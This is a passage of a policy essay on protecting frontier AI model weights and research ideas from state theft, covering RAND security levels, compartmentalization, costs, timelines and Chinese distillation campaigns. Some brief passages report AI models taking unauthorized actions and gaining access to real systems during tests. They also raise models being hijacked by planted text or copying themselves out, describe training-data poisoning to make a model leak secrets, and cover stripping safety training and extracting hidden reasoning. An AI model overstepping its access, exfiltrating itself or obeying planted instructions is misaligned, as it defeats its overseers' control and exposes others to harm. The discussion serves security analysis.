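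Two episodes in 2026 suggest that Anthropic sometimes fails to notice problems quickly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. In the other episode, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. This route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but, as with Ding, it learned from an outside tip.

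Nobody took the weights in that case, so the contractors lost access to the model as soon as Anthropic closed the route. Someone who had copied the weights could have kept using them. In an April report, Anthropic admitted that it had made errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed a significant risk with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

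### AI that finds software flaws

Many of the attacks on RAND's list start with a software flaw, and AI has become very good at finding such flaws. In a July working draft on AI security policy, the security engineer ekr (2026) judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time, despite some progress in using AI for defence.

Recent accidents show that models can get into ordinary computer systems without anyone intending it. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company was testing the models without their usual restrictions on hacking, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos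 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during a test. These incidents do not show that a model could break into an SL5 facility.

Criminals and spies can use the same abilities on purpose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic is more worried about attackers using AI to work faster, against more parts of a target and with fewer resources, than about the number of new flaws AI might find.

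If AI agents can do much of the work of skilled hackers, RAND's grading of attackers becomes less reliable, because it depends partly on how many people an operation employs. A routine operation with 100 people might achieve what once took 1,000, and a top-priority operation could be stronger than the one SL5 was designed to stop. A stolen model that is good at hacking could also help the thief steal the next one.

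Defenders also have some advantages. A developer can search its own code with its best model before releasing that model, and fix the flaws it finds. This helps less when there is more code, because the defender has to fix nearly every flaw and the attacker may need only one. Leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to IFP, a think tank that has proposed government measures to make SL5 possible. A weight enclave runs far less software, so AI might help its owner check nearly all of it. If AI also makes formal proofs easier to produce, engineers could verify larger systems than they can now.

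AI therefore probably makes large, connected systems easier to attack, at least for now, and may make small, isolated ones easier to defend. AI offers less protection against bribed employees or altered chips.

An attacker who slipped misleading text or code past the screening might turn an AI model working inside the facility into an unwitting insider, and ekr notes that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely. A model might also try to copy itself out without an attacker's help. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a form of insider threat but leave specific measures against it to later versions of the standard.

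### What only the government can supply

A company can build windowless rooms, limit outbound data and require two people to approve a transfer without government help. Vetting staff alone is harder, because a private employer can use only the records the law lets it see, and some states restrict how closely it may monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. If not, they suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers, none of which requires the government to own the company.

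The government also controls some useful equipment. Its contractors can use encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, and they can obtain chips from approved suppliers through the Trusted Foundry programme. Private companies can use that programme only when working for the government, so an AI company would need a suitable contract but wouldn't need to be owned by the government.

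Government inspectors could also provide a more independent check. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives. IFP wants the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to help audit software for possible attacks. In July 2026 the government's standards institute, NIST, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their defences. The NIST draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for new technical standards for high-security data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

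Only a state can defend a site against armed break-ins and military takeover, the most violent methods on RAND's list. But soldiers or federal guards could protect a privately owned data center just as well as a government-owned one, if the government agreed to send them.

Some of Anthropic's models already run on classified systems. Its February report lists versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work from an accredited network. The most capable of these models in February was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's best. Running finished models there is much easier than training a new one would be, but Anthropic did it while remaining a private company.

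Companies may still hold back for the competitive reasons Aschenbrenner describes. In February 2026 Anthropic published safety recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them unilaterally. A legal requirement would bind its American competitors too.

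## Can research ideas be kept secret at all?

The enclaves and data caps that protect model weights are much less effective at protecting algorithmic insights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that many of the industry's secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He thought spies were almost certainly targeting companies like his and wanted the US government to step in.

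At least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and many other cases probably never became public. Google's loss to Ding may be one of the two. The other may be a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which exposed internal details of the company's AI development, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

### How RAND studied the problem

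Brass-Gershovich and colleagues developed the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) from a literature search and the opinions of 20 experts. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Eight of the 20 also gave 45-minute interviews. The experts judged which methods of theft were feasible for each grade of attacker and which ones a defender could counter. Where attackers seemed to have the advantage, the researchers made the level stricter.

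A panel like this can list the ways secrets get out and say roughly which are easiest, but it can't measure how often thefts happen or test whether the proposed defences work. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted into a five-point scale. The full scores are supposed to be in an appendix, but it contains none, so outsiders can't tell a near-unanimous judgment from a close one.

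The panel also leaned heavily towards security, with four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying, but only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist. People who attend the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had a chance to comment on a draft. Even so, the findings on how secrets leak deserve more trust than any judgment about what researchers could put up with.

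### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep model weights on servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, which rules out whole classes of attack. No such rule would work for a training method, because it may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name six relevant properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to guard, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. A useful example is OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning model", which means it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

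| Property | Which insights are safer | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Long, intricate ones that nobody could memorize | The basic idea fits in a sentence; the full training recipe doesn't |
| Access | Ones that few people need for their work | OpenAI let only approved staff discuss the project |
| Medium | Ones kept in a single, well-guarded place | Code, documents, office conversation and memory |
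| Observability | Ones that leave no trace in the product | Users could see that the model paused to reason |
| Transferability | Ones that work on a single system, which are less worth stealing | Other developers could apply the idea to their own models |
| Shelf life | Ones that soon go out of date, which are also less worth stealing | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model within months |

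OpenAI guarded o1 closely during development, but releasing the model revealed the most important fact about it, that the approach worked. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. OpenAI's defenders say DeepSeek trained it partly on ChatGPT's answers, so R1 doesn't show how quickly an honest competitor would have built a similar model. The details of OpenAI's method may have stayed secret much longer than the basic idea.

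Sometimes an idea gets out even before the model that uses it is released. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, but made it reveal less of its reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, gave the technique's reported name, "recurrent depth". The name is far from enough to reproduce the technique, but a rival's researchers can use it to decide where to look.

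Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how complicated it is. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. Guarding a few large, obvious assets is therefore not enough.

### How insights leak

The RAND researchers list 44 methods of attack. They took 38 of them from the earlier study of weights and added six that apply specifically to insights:

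- drawing secrets out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing a two-terabyte file, but one photograph of a whiteboard can capture an idea. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. Those were ordinary offices, and a guarded laboratory should do better. But government buildings are vulnerable too. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until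 1952.

The experts worried most about human sources. An employee can give away a secret at a conference or over dinner without realizing that the other person works for an intelligence service. AI researchers are easy targets because their profession values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner goes further and says a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He argues that research insights need protection strong enough to stop a state years before model weights do.

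The experts also thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, careless former employees and open-source software that has been tampered with. These methods exploit the defender's mistakes, most of which are cheap to fix. A company could therefore prevent many leaks without building isolated facilities. A government project that built such facilities but neglected passwords would repeat the Office of Personnel Management's failure.

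AI coding assistants are a newer problem. One that can read a company's entire codebase might show one team's methods to another team that isn't allowed to see them. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let outsiders extract code and passwords from private projects.

### Compartmentalization, level by level

Almost all the experts agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how this would work by tracing one request through an imaginary company. One team has found a way to train models with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on another team, is choosing training data and wants to know how well the method works with different kinds of data.

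With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds basic security such as encrypted messages, but any employee can still open any team's files, so a thief needs only one person's password.

**ISL2** relies on custom. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary instead of the recipe. No software enforces this, but a thief who takes over Chen's account now gets only her team's work and whatever others have sent her.

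**ISL3** makes the custom formal. Each compartment has a code name, a list of authorized people and its own non-disclosure agreement. For example, when a member of the training team sends another compartment a summary that leaves out the techniques, software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. The company also screens new employees, bans personal devices from AI research and stops outsiders from seeing in through its windows. Security-conscious defence contractors already accept roughly these restrictions.

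**ISL4** gives each compartment its own encryption keys. An attacker who controlled every server in Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the other one beyond her summary. Two people must approve that summary, which carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. The company also circulates slightly altered versions of its secrets to trace leaks. Employees need permission to travel abroad, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure rooms.

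**ISL5** separates people as well as data. Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment, so her request goes through an administrator. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive with two people present. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Everyone with access needs a security clearance or an equivalent check. Staff can't work on insights remotely, the company restricts their travel, and some might have to live on or beside the site.

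These walls limit what a spy can take, but they don't reduce the chance that one of 300 employees is a spy. If the project had six equal compartments, a spy in one would know roughly a sixth of its secrets, and a rival would need five more recruits to learn the rest. Recruiting that many would be hard even for a top-priority operation. But the secrets won't be equally valuable, and a rival with a spy in the compartment that has the best idea may not need the others. Somebody must also decide how the pieces fit together, and that person would know nearly as much as Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

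### Why researchers resist it

Chen's request succeeds because she knows what to ask for. But researchers often make progress by noticing that a colleague's failed experiment explains their own odd result, and they can't request a summary of an experiment they have never heard of. The parts of an AI system also affect each other. A change in the training data can alter which training method works best, and the choice of chips can make a clever design too slow to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ban on belonging to two top compartments is especially hard to reconcile with AI research, which often requires combining insights from several fields.

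OpenAI has tried a milder form of compartmentalization, which it calls "information tenting". Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that during the development of o1, only staff with permission could talk about the project in shared office areas. One person familiar with the rules complained, "You either had everything or nothing." City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. OpenAI has since refined the system.

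By mid-2025 OpenAI had also tightened its vetting of staff, a change that reportedly sped up after DeepSeek's January release (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025)). The Decoder reports that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. All four outlets were relaying one Financial Times story based on unnamed sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence. If the story is right, a private company adopted several ISL3 and ISL4 measures without a government order.

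OpenAI could also respond to the complaint about "everything or nothing" by sharing summaries. In the RAND example, Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe, and it is enough for her decision. Writing good summaries takes up the time of the people who know most, but it would remove some of the frustration without exposing the recipe.

The RAND panel disagreed most about the strictest measures. Several experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, whereas most of the intelligence experts thought them essential against a state. The difference may reflect the groups' experience. Intelligence officers know about bugging operations that never become public, but they have also spent their careers in organizations that treat such measures as normal.

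Lost productivity was just as controversial. Experts who favoured strict security generally accepted that it would greatly reduce productivity, and those who stressed this drawback generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the lost productivity. The panel did not try to measure how much strict security would slow research.

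AI could eventually ease the conflict. If AI agents ran most of the experiments, fewer people would need to know the results, and more of the secrets would be in files that a project could guard almost like model weights. Agents also wouldn't let secrets slip in social conversation. But an agent that worked across every compartment would have access to all the secrets, and anyone who could question it freely might learn them all.

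### What a stolen insight is worth

A stolen insight could improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though unlike stolen weights, it gives them nothing usable on the first day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its publication could have made each new generation of its models more useful.

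A rival that stole a research insight would still need models to apply it to. An insight multiplies the effect of the computing power a developer already has. If it made training ten times more efficient, a rival with a tenth of the American project's computing power could match the project, other things being equal, but a rival with a hundredth would still have only a tenth of what it needed. Either rival would also need suitable data and engineers who could get an unfamiliar method working. A thief who lacked these resources could sell the secret to someone who had them.

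DeepSeek is weaker evidence than people often assume that good methods can make up for scarce hardware. The $5.6 million it reported spending on computing for its V3 model covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the usual trend. He was concerned because, for the first time, a Chinese company had matched the engineering innovations of the leading American developers.

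The historical trend gives a rough idea of how much time a theft could save. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, the whole field takes about 27 months to achieve a tenfold improvement. On Amodei's estimate that costs fall fourfold each year, the same improvement takes about 20 months. Stealing one insight that gives a tenfold improvement could therefore save a rival around two years, if the rival would not otherwise have found the idea or a substitute. Few insights are worth that much, and many rivals would find a substitute sooner.

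The shelf life of research ideas varies from weeks to years, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will last. An owner therefore has to guard some ideas that competitors are about to discover anyway. But when shelf life is short, protection can be useful without being permanent. Suppose a rival would have discovered a method on its own after 15 months. Stealing it in the first week saves the rival more than a year, while stealing it after 12 months saves only three. Delaying theft is less useful for model weights, because a thief can use a stolen model at once and may do better to wait for the most capable one.

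### What government control would add

The government's clearest advantage is legal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, so a researcher who changes jobs can lawfully take a good deal of know-how with them. Classification covers secret information in a file or in someone's memory, and the duty to protect it continues after the person leaves. That duty would probably deter careless talk and paid consulting more than it would a committed spy.

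A merged project would also stop researchers from moving between American competitors. Such moves mostly spread secrets within the United States, but each additional company that learns an idea gives China another place to steal it. However, separate companies also limit what one spy can steal, since a spy at Anthropic doesn't automatically learn what OpenAI knows. A national project that pooled everyone's ideas would have to restrict access internally to restore that protection, which would give up part of the benefit of pooling.

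ISL5, like SL5 for weights, would be difficult to achieve without government help, but the government can give that help to contractors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks the field's greatest needs, with a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first and partnerships between government and private laboratories sixth. Such a partnership would let companies adopt protections that none could manage alone, while remaining privately owned.

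Changing who owns the work can't make researchers forget ideas, and no owner can hide an approach that a released model makes obvious. A national project could conceal more by keeping its best model for internal use, but private companies could do that too. If Harris and Harris are right that Beijing already knows the companies' algorithmic secrets, a national project could protect only what its researchers discovered after it began.

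Requiring clearances could even cause leaks at the start. The strictest version of ISL5 would limit access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. As of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Some have since become American citizens, but many would wait a long time for a clearance or never get one. If the project turned them away, they would lose their jobs but still know their employers' current methods, and Chinese companies would be eager to hire them.

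## What would state-proof security cost in money, time and research speed?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the total cost of SL5, the level of protection needed against a top-priority Chinese operation. Public sources give one rough guess at the money, many descriptions of expensive measures without prices, and somewhat better estimates of the time. The effect on research speed is the least certain, but it may matter more than the money.

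### Money

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. He gave no breakdown and warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. If he is right, a company would have to raise its budget by half to keep doing the same amount of research.

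The guess dates from February 2024, and budgets have grown enormously since then, largely to pay for chips and data centers. Some security costs, such as shielding each rack, rise with the amount of hardware, while others, such as vetting researchers, barely change. Security might therefore take a smaller share of a budget now than it did then, but nobody seems to have calculated it.

Some analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. At that scale, every 1% that security added would cost $10 billion. The actual cost could be much smaller, because only the sites that hold the most advanced models would need SL5.

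Hardware is especially hard to price. Harris and Harris say that SL5 would require American-made components, or ones trusted enough for the government's most secret work. Current practice is far from that. The Taiwanese company ASPEED, for example, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the final installation. A former state hacker called the work "a mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project that size.

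Harris and Harris argue that the money would not be wasted even if AGI is decades away, because people would still use the extra power, chips and data centers. This is a good argument for spending on power plants but a weaker one for spending on shielded walls and guards.

An SL5 facility would also be expensive to run. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so some breakdowns would last longer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that suspected break-ins can also interrupt computing, because the owner may have to stop work to contain them. If a $10 billion cluster of chips wears out in four years, each idle day wastes nearly $7 million. Protecting research ideas adds further costs, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At the fourth level the owner has to replace hardware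 at short, fixed intervals, and at the fifth it may need several secure buildings and a separate supply chain for each compartment.

For a company, the largest cost might be lost sales. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, so a company that put its best model behind SL5 defences would have to sell access to a weaker one. The loss would be much smaller for a project that kept its best model for its own researchers.

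Lower levels of protection are far less demanding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels for insights impose little burden, and that many developers may already meet them. RAND lists urgent measures for protecting weights, such as keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, and says a company could complete most of them in about a year if it prioritized them. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, according to Ladish, and the company planned to double it.

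### Refitting existing data centers

Harris and Harris think owners probably can't upgrade their existing data centers to SL5, which would be much cheaper and faster than building new ones. To block the faint signals that electronics give off, builders have to shield the rooms, keep ventilation ducts away from sensitive equipment and use optical fibre instead of copper where possible. These choices are hard to change later because they determine where the walls, ducts and cables go. The threat is real, at least on a small scale. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used.

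Their evidence comes mostly from interviews. Several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed with the security expert who thought SL5 would need new buildings. The two also toured an AI data center in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence staff. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes Edouard Harris warning of "dozens of datacenter sites that are essentially stranded assets".

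This, like the rest of the study, is hard to check because of anonymous sources and redactions, and the tour covered only one site. OpenAI told Perrigo that the study's claims about it "appear outdated", but it seems to have been answering a claim about unfixed software flaws, so its reply is little evidence about buildings.

Harris and Harris also leave the question slightly open, because they want the government to fund quick trials of both refitted and new data centers, and expect some trials to fail. Other specialists make more modest claims. Thiergart and colleagues say only that owners can't add the slowest measures at short notice. IAPS says that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary.

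A project that wanted SL5 should therefore plan on new buildings. Older data centers would probably keep some value, because they could still run less sensitive models for ordinary customers.

### Time

The claim that SL5 might take five years comes from RAND, whose 2024 study says that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gives five years only as an example and shows no calculation behind it. A few months before the full study came out, Ladish credited RAND with the idea that some of the research and development alone might take that long. He didn't know whether it was true and hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

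RAND also said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In August 2026, it said that owners could use proven technology to build SL5 data centers for finished models. Both statements can be true because the 2026 design covers only running a finished model, while the 2024 study covered training, research, internal use, public access and models that customers run on their own premises.

The 2026 design also follows the earlier study's recommendation to develop hardware that lets people use a model without access to its weights. Two years of work may have made this easier. But a project trying to reach AGI would still need somewhere to train the model.

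The table shows when each part might be ready if work began in January 2027.

| Task | Estimated time | Ready by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the urgent measures for weights | About a year | Early 2028 | RAND |
| SL4 | At least 1.5 to 2 years | Mid-2028 to early 2029, or later | Harris and Harris |
| A new data center | Can take well over a year | 2028 or later | Harris and Harris |
| A large gas power plant | 5 to 7 years, or just over 2 without permit and supply delays | 2032 to 2034, or early 2029 | Harris and Harris |
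| Chips with the protections SL5 needs | "Years" | Unknown | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Full SL5 | Perhaps 5 years | 2032 | RAND |

AI companies expect very capable systems sooner than most of these dates. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. Aschenbrenner expects stolen weights to become decisive once AI research is automated, which could happen before AGI. If these forecasts are right, a project that began in 2027 might reach SL4 at about the time it needed SL5.

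The 2032 date is probably too pessimistic, because the SL5 Task Force has been working since March 2025. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, four to five years after RAND's study, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That would require preparing the buildings and chips in advance, perhaps years before anyone was sure of needing them. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in May 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late", according to a transcript of her talk *Security*.

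### Staff

A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. That is one person's impression, while Mahmood's figure of 38% counts top researchers who earned their first degrees in China. Neither figure shows how many researchers would be ineligible for a clearance, because that depends mainly on citizenship.

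For example, if 55% of a 300-person team were born abroad and half of those 165 people had become American citizens, the other 80 or so would need an exception to the usual rule. In *Security*, Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of the companies' technical staff aren't citizens, that some of them may hold critical positions, and that the companies cannot replace them. Her figures are also informal, based on her dealings with the companies.

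She considers American clearances too slow for the AI industry. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris the same about Top Secret clearances and added that the investigations miss useful evidence, including much that is public. One expert said an investigation might miss a criminal record in one county if the person had moved across the country. Neither source includes a figure for how long clearances take, but if clearing 300 researchers took nine months and none could work in the meantime, the project would lose 225 researcher-years.

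Harris and Harris propose a faster vetting system. Private firms would carry out better checks, the government would accept the results, and an executive order would protect companies that dismissed people because of them. They would also greatly expand Limited Access Authorization, a programme that helps US national laboratories hire foreign specialists. With these changes, a project would lose fewer researchers, but each exception would make its security depend more on the quality of the checks.

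Nobody has published an estimate of how many researchers would leave or fail the vetting. Some would certainly dislike the conditions. Harris and Harris describe the normal requirements for work on weapons of mass destruction, which include continuous monitoring, detailed questions about family and travel, and handing over personal phones for inspection. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get the leading engineers to move to a remote site because none of them want to. The best researchers have the most job offers, so a project that lost 10% of its staff could lose more than 10% of its ability.

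### The transition

Rivals would keep whatever they had stolen before a new project began, and Harris and Harris would assume that this includes every current algorithmic secret. Old secrets lose value as the field advances, but the project's lead would start to grow only when the leaks stopped. If the project took two years to become secure, rivals might also obtain most of what it discovered in that time.

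The move would create new openings for a thief. While the old and new sites both held secrets, the project would have more places to guard than the companies had before or than it would have later. Its managers would also have to find every old copy of the weights. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. The Foundation for American Innovation says that each copy developers save during training is a portable version of the model, and that existing standards do not adequately cover control of access to these copies.

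Moving researchers into a government project would be harder than moving files, because the researchers would need security clearances. Managers could make them wait for clearances, which would delay the work, or let them work without clearances, which would leave the largest security gap open. A rival that knew the gap was about to close would have a strong incentive to steal as much as it could beforehand.

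The project could reduce the exposure by leaving the existing models where they are and training the next one entirely inside the new facility, so that its weights never exist anywhere less secure. But the facility has to be ready before training begins, so the project might have to delay its most important model or train it at a less secure site. This approach also does little to protect research ideas, which the staff would bring with them and might already have discussed with former colleagues.

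### Weighing slower research against theft

Suppose strict security slows research by 25% for 24 months, so the project loses 6 months of progress. If a theft would erase a 12-month lead, security has to reduce the chance of theft by 50 percentage points to offset that loss. In general, the reduction needed is the progress lost divided by the lead that a theft would erase.

| Slowdown | Period | Progress lost | Lead a theft would cost | Reduction in risk needed |
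|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 50 points |
| 10% | 24 months | 2.4 months | 12 months | 20 points |
| 2% | 24 months | 0.5 months | 12 months | 4 points |
| 25% | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months | 25 points |
| 25% | 24 months | 6 months | 24 months | 25 points |
| 25% | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 100 points |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | 100 points |

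The result depends heavily on the slowdown, which nobody seems to have measured. Aschenbrenner's 10% was only an example. In *Security*, Thiergart says that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed most about the measures likely to harm productivity. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

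Better tools could reduce the slowdown. RAND thinks interfaces that prevent copying would resolve much of the argument over access. Harris and Harris want industry to develop, with government support, software that makes high-security research less cumbersome. They think workable prototypes could be ready within a year. It makes sense to start with measures like these and with the cheap basic ones. A measure that slows research by 2% is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 4 points.

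The possible benefit also depends on the initial risk of theft. If that risk is only 40%, no security system can reduce it by 50 points, so a 25% slowdown for two years is not worth it on these terms. Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought theft probable even after an all-out private effort, but less than 10% likely under something like a government project. If "probable" means 60%, the reduction is at least 50 points, just enough to justify the slowdown in the first row of the table. That calculation treats the whole 25% slowdown as additional, although an all-out private effort would also slow research.

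RAND's experts disagreed even more widely about how well the strictest measures work. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others, at the opposite extreme, believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 makes sense only if the truth lies between these views, since otherwise it would waste research time by adding nothing to SL3 or by failing anyway.

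Averages can also mislead, because some months of a lead matter more than others. Suppose a project has a 12-month lead and a 50% risk of a theft that would erase it. Strict security would remove that risk but use up 6 months of the lead. The project keeps 6 months on average with or without security. If it needs 6 months to make its AI safe, security guarantees enough time. If it needs 9 months, it will have enough time only if it goes without strict security and avoids theft.

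The calculation leaves out the misuse of stolen models, which has little to do with leads. Ladish reports that his group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Anyone who stole a far more capable model could try the same. Harris and Harris note that Russia, which lacks the chips and specialists to train a leading model, may have enough computing power to run a stolen one. Counting the danger of misuse as equal to losing another 6 months of lead would raise the total loss from a theft to 18 months and lower the reduction needed in the first row from 50 points to 33.

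Slower research also delays whatever good the AI would do, in medicine for example, which counts against the security measures. But a project might want to slow down anyway to test its models. If it would have spent 3 of the 6 lost months on testing, and could test while the security measures held up other work, the measures would add only 3 months of delay, and a 25-point reduction in risk would be enough to justify them.

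## Could rivals catch up without spying on the project?

Even without spies inside a national project, rivals could learn from its products, read published research, hire experienced people and make their own discoveries. In 2026 American officials complained about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Distillation works through the product a company sells, so guards and background checks at the laboratory don't stop it.

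### How distillation works

A Chinese developer that wants to distil an American model first has to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. It can open accounts under false names, or use a "transfer station", a grey-market service that passes on requests and hides who sent them. It then sends the model a huge number of questions chosen to draw out a particular skill, such as repairing faulty code. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest.

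Training adjusts the student model's weights to make it more likely to produce each successive word of the teacher's answer. The teacher's weights never leave their data center, and the student can have a quite different architecture. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to words it didn't output. An outside customer usually sees only the answer itself, so it gets less information from each answer and has to collect more of them.

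The reasoning behind a model's answer is especially useful for training, and developers often hide it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one workaround, asking the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

Spreading the questions over many accounts makes them hard to spot. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a review of the evidence by the think tank SCSP, Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. They used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about six weeks in the spring of 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

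### The accusations of 2026

In April, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave details in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's own counts, which cover different periods.

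| Company | Period alleged by the agencies | American models allegedly distilled | Claude exchanges reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Over 28.8 million |
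| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | No figure |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | No figure |

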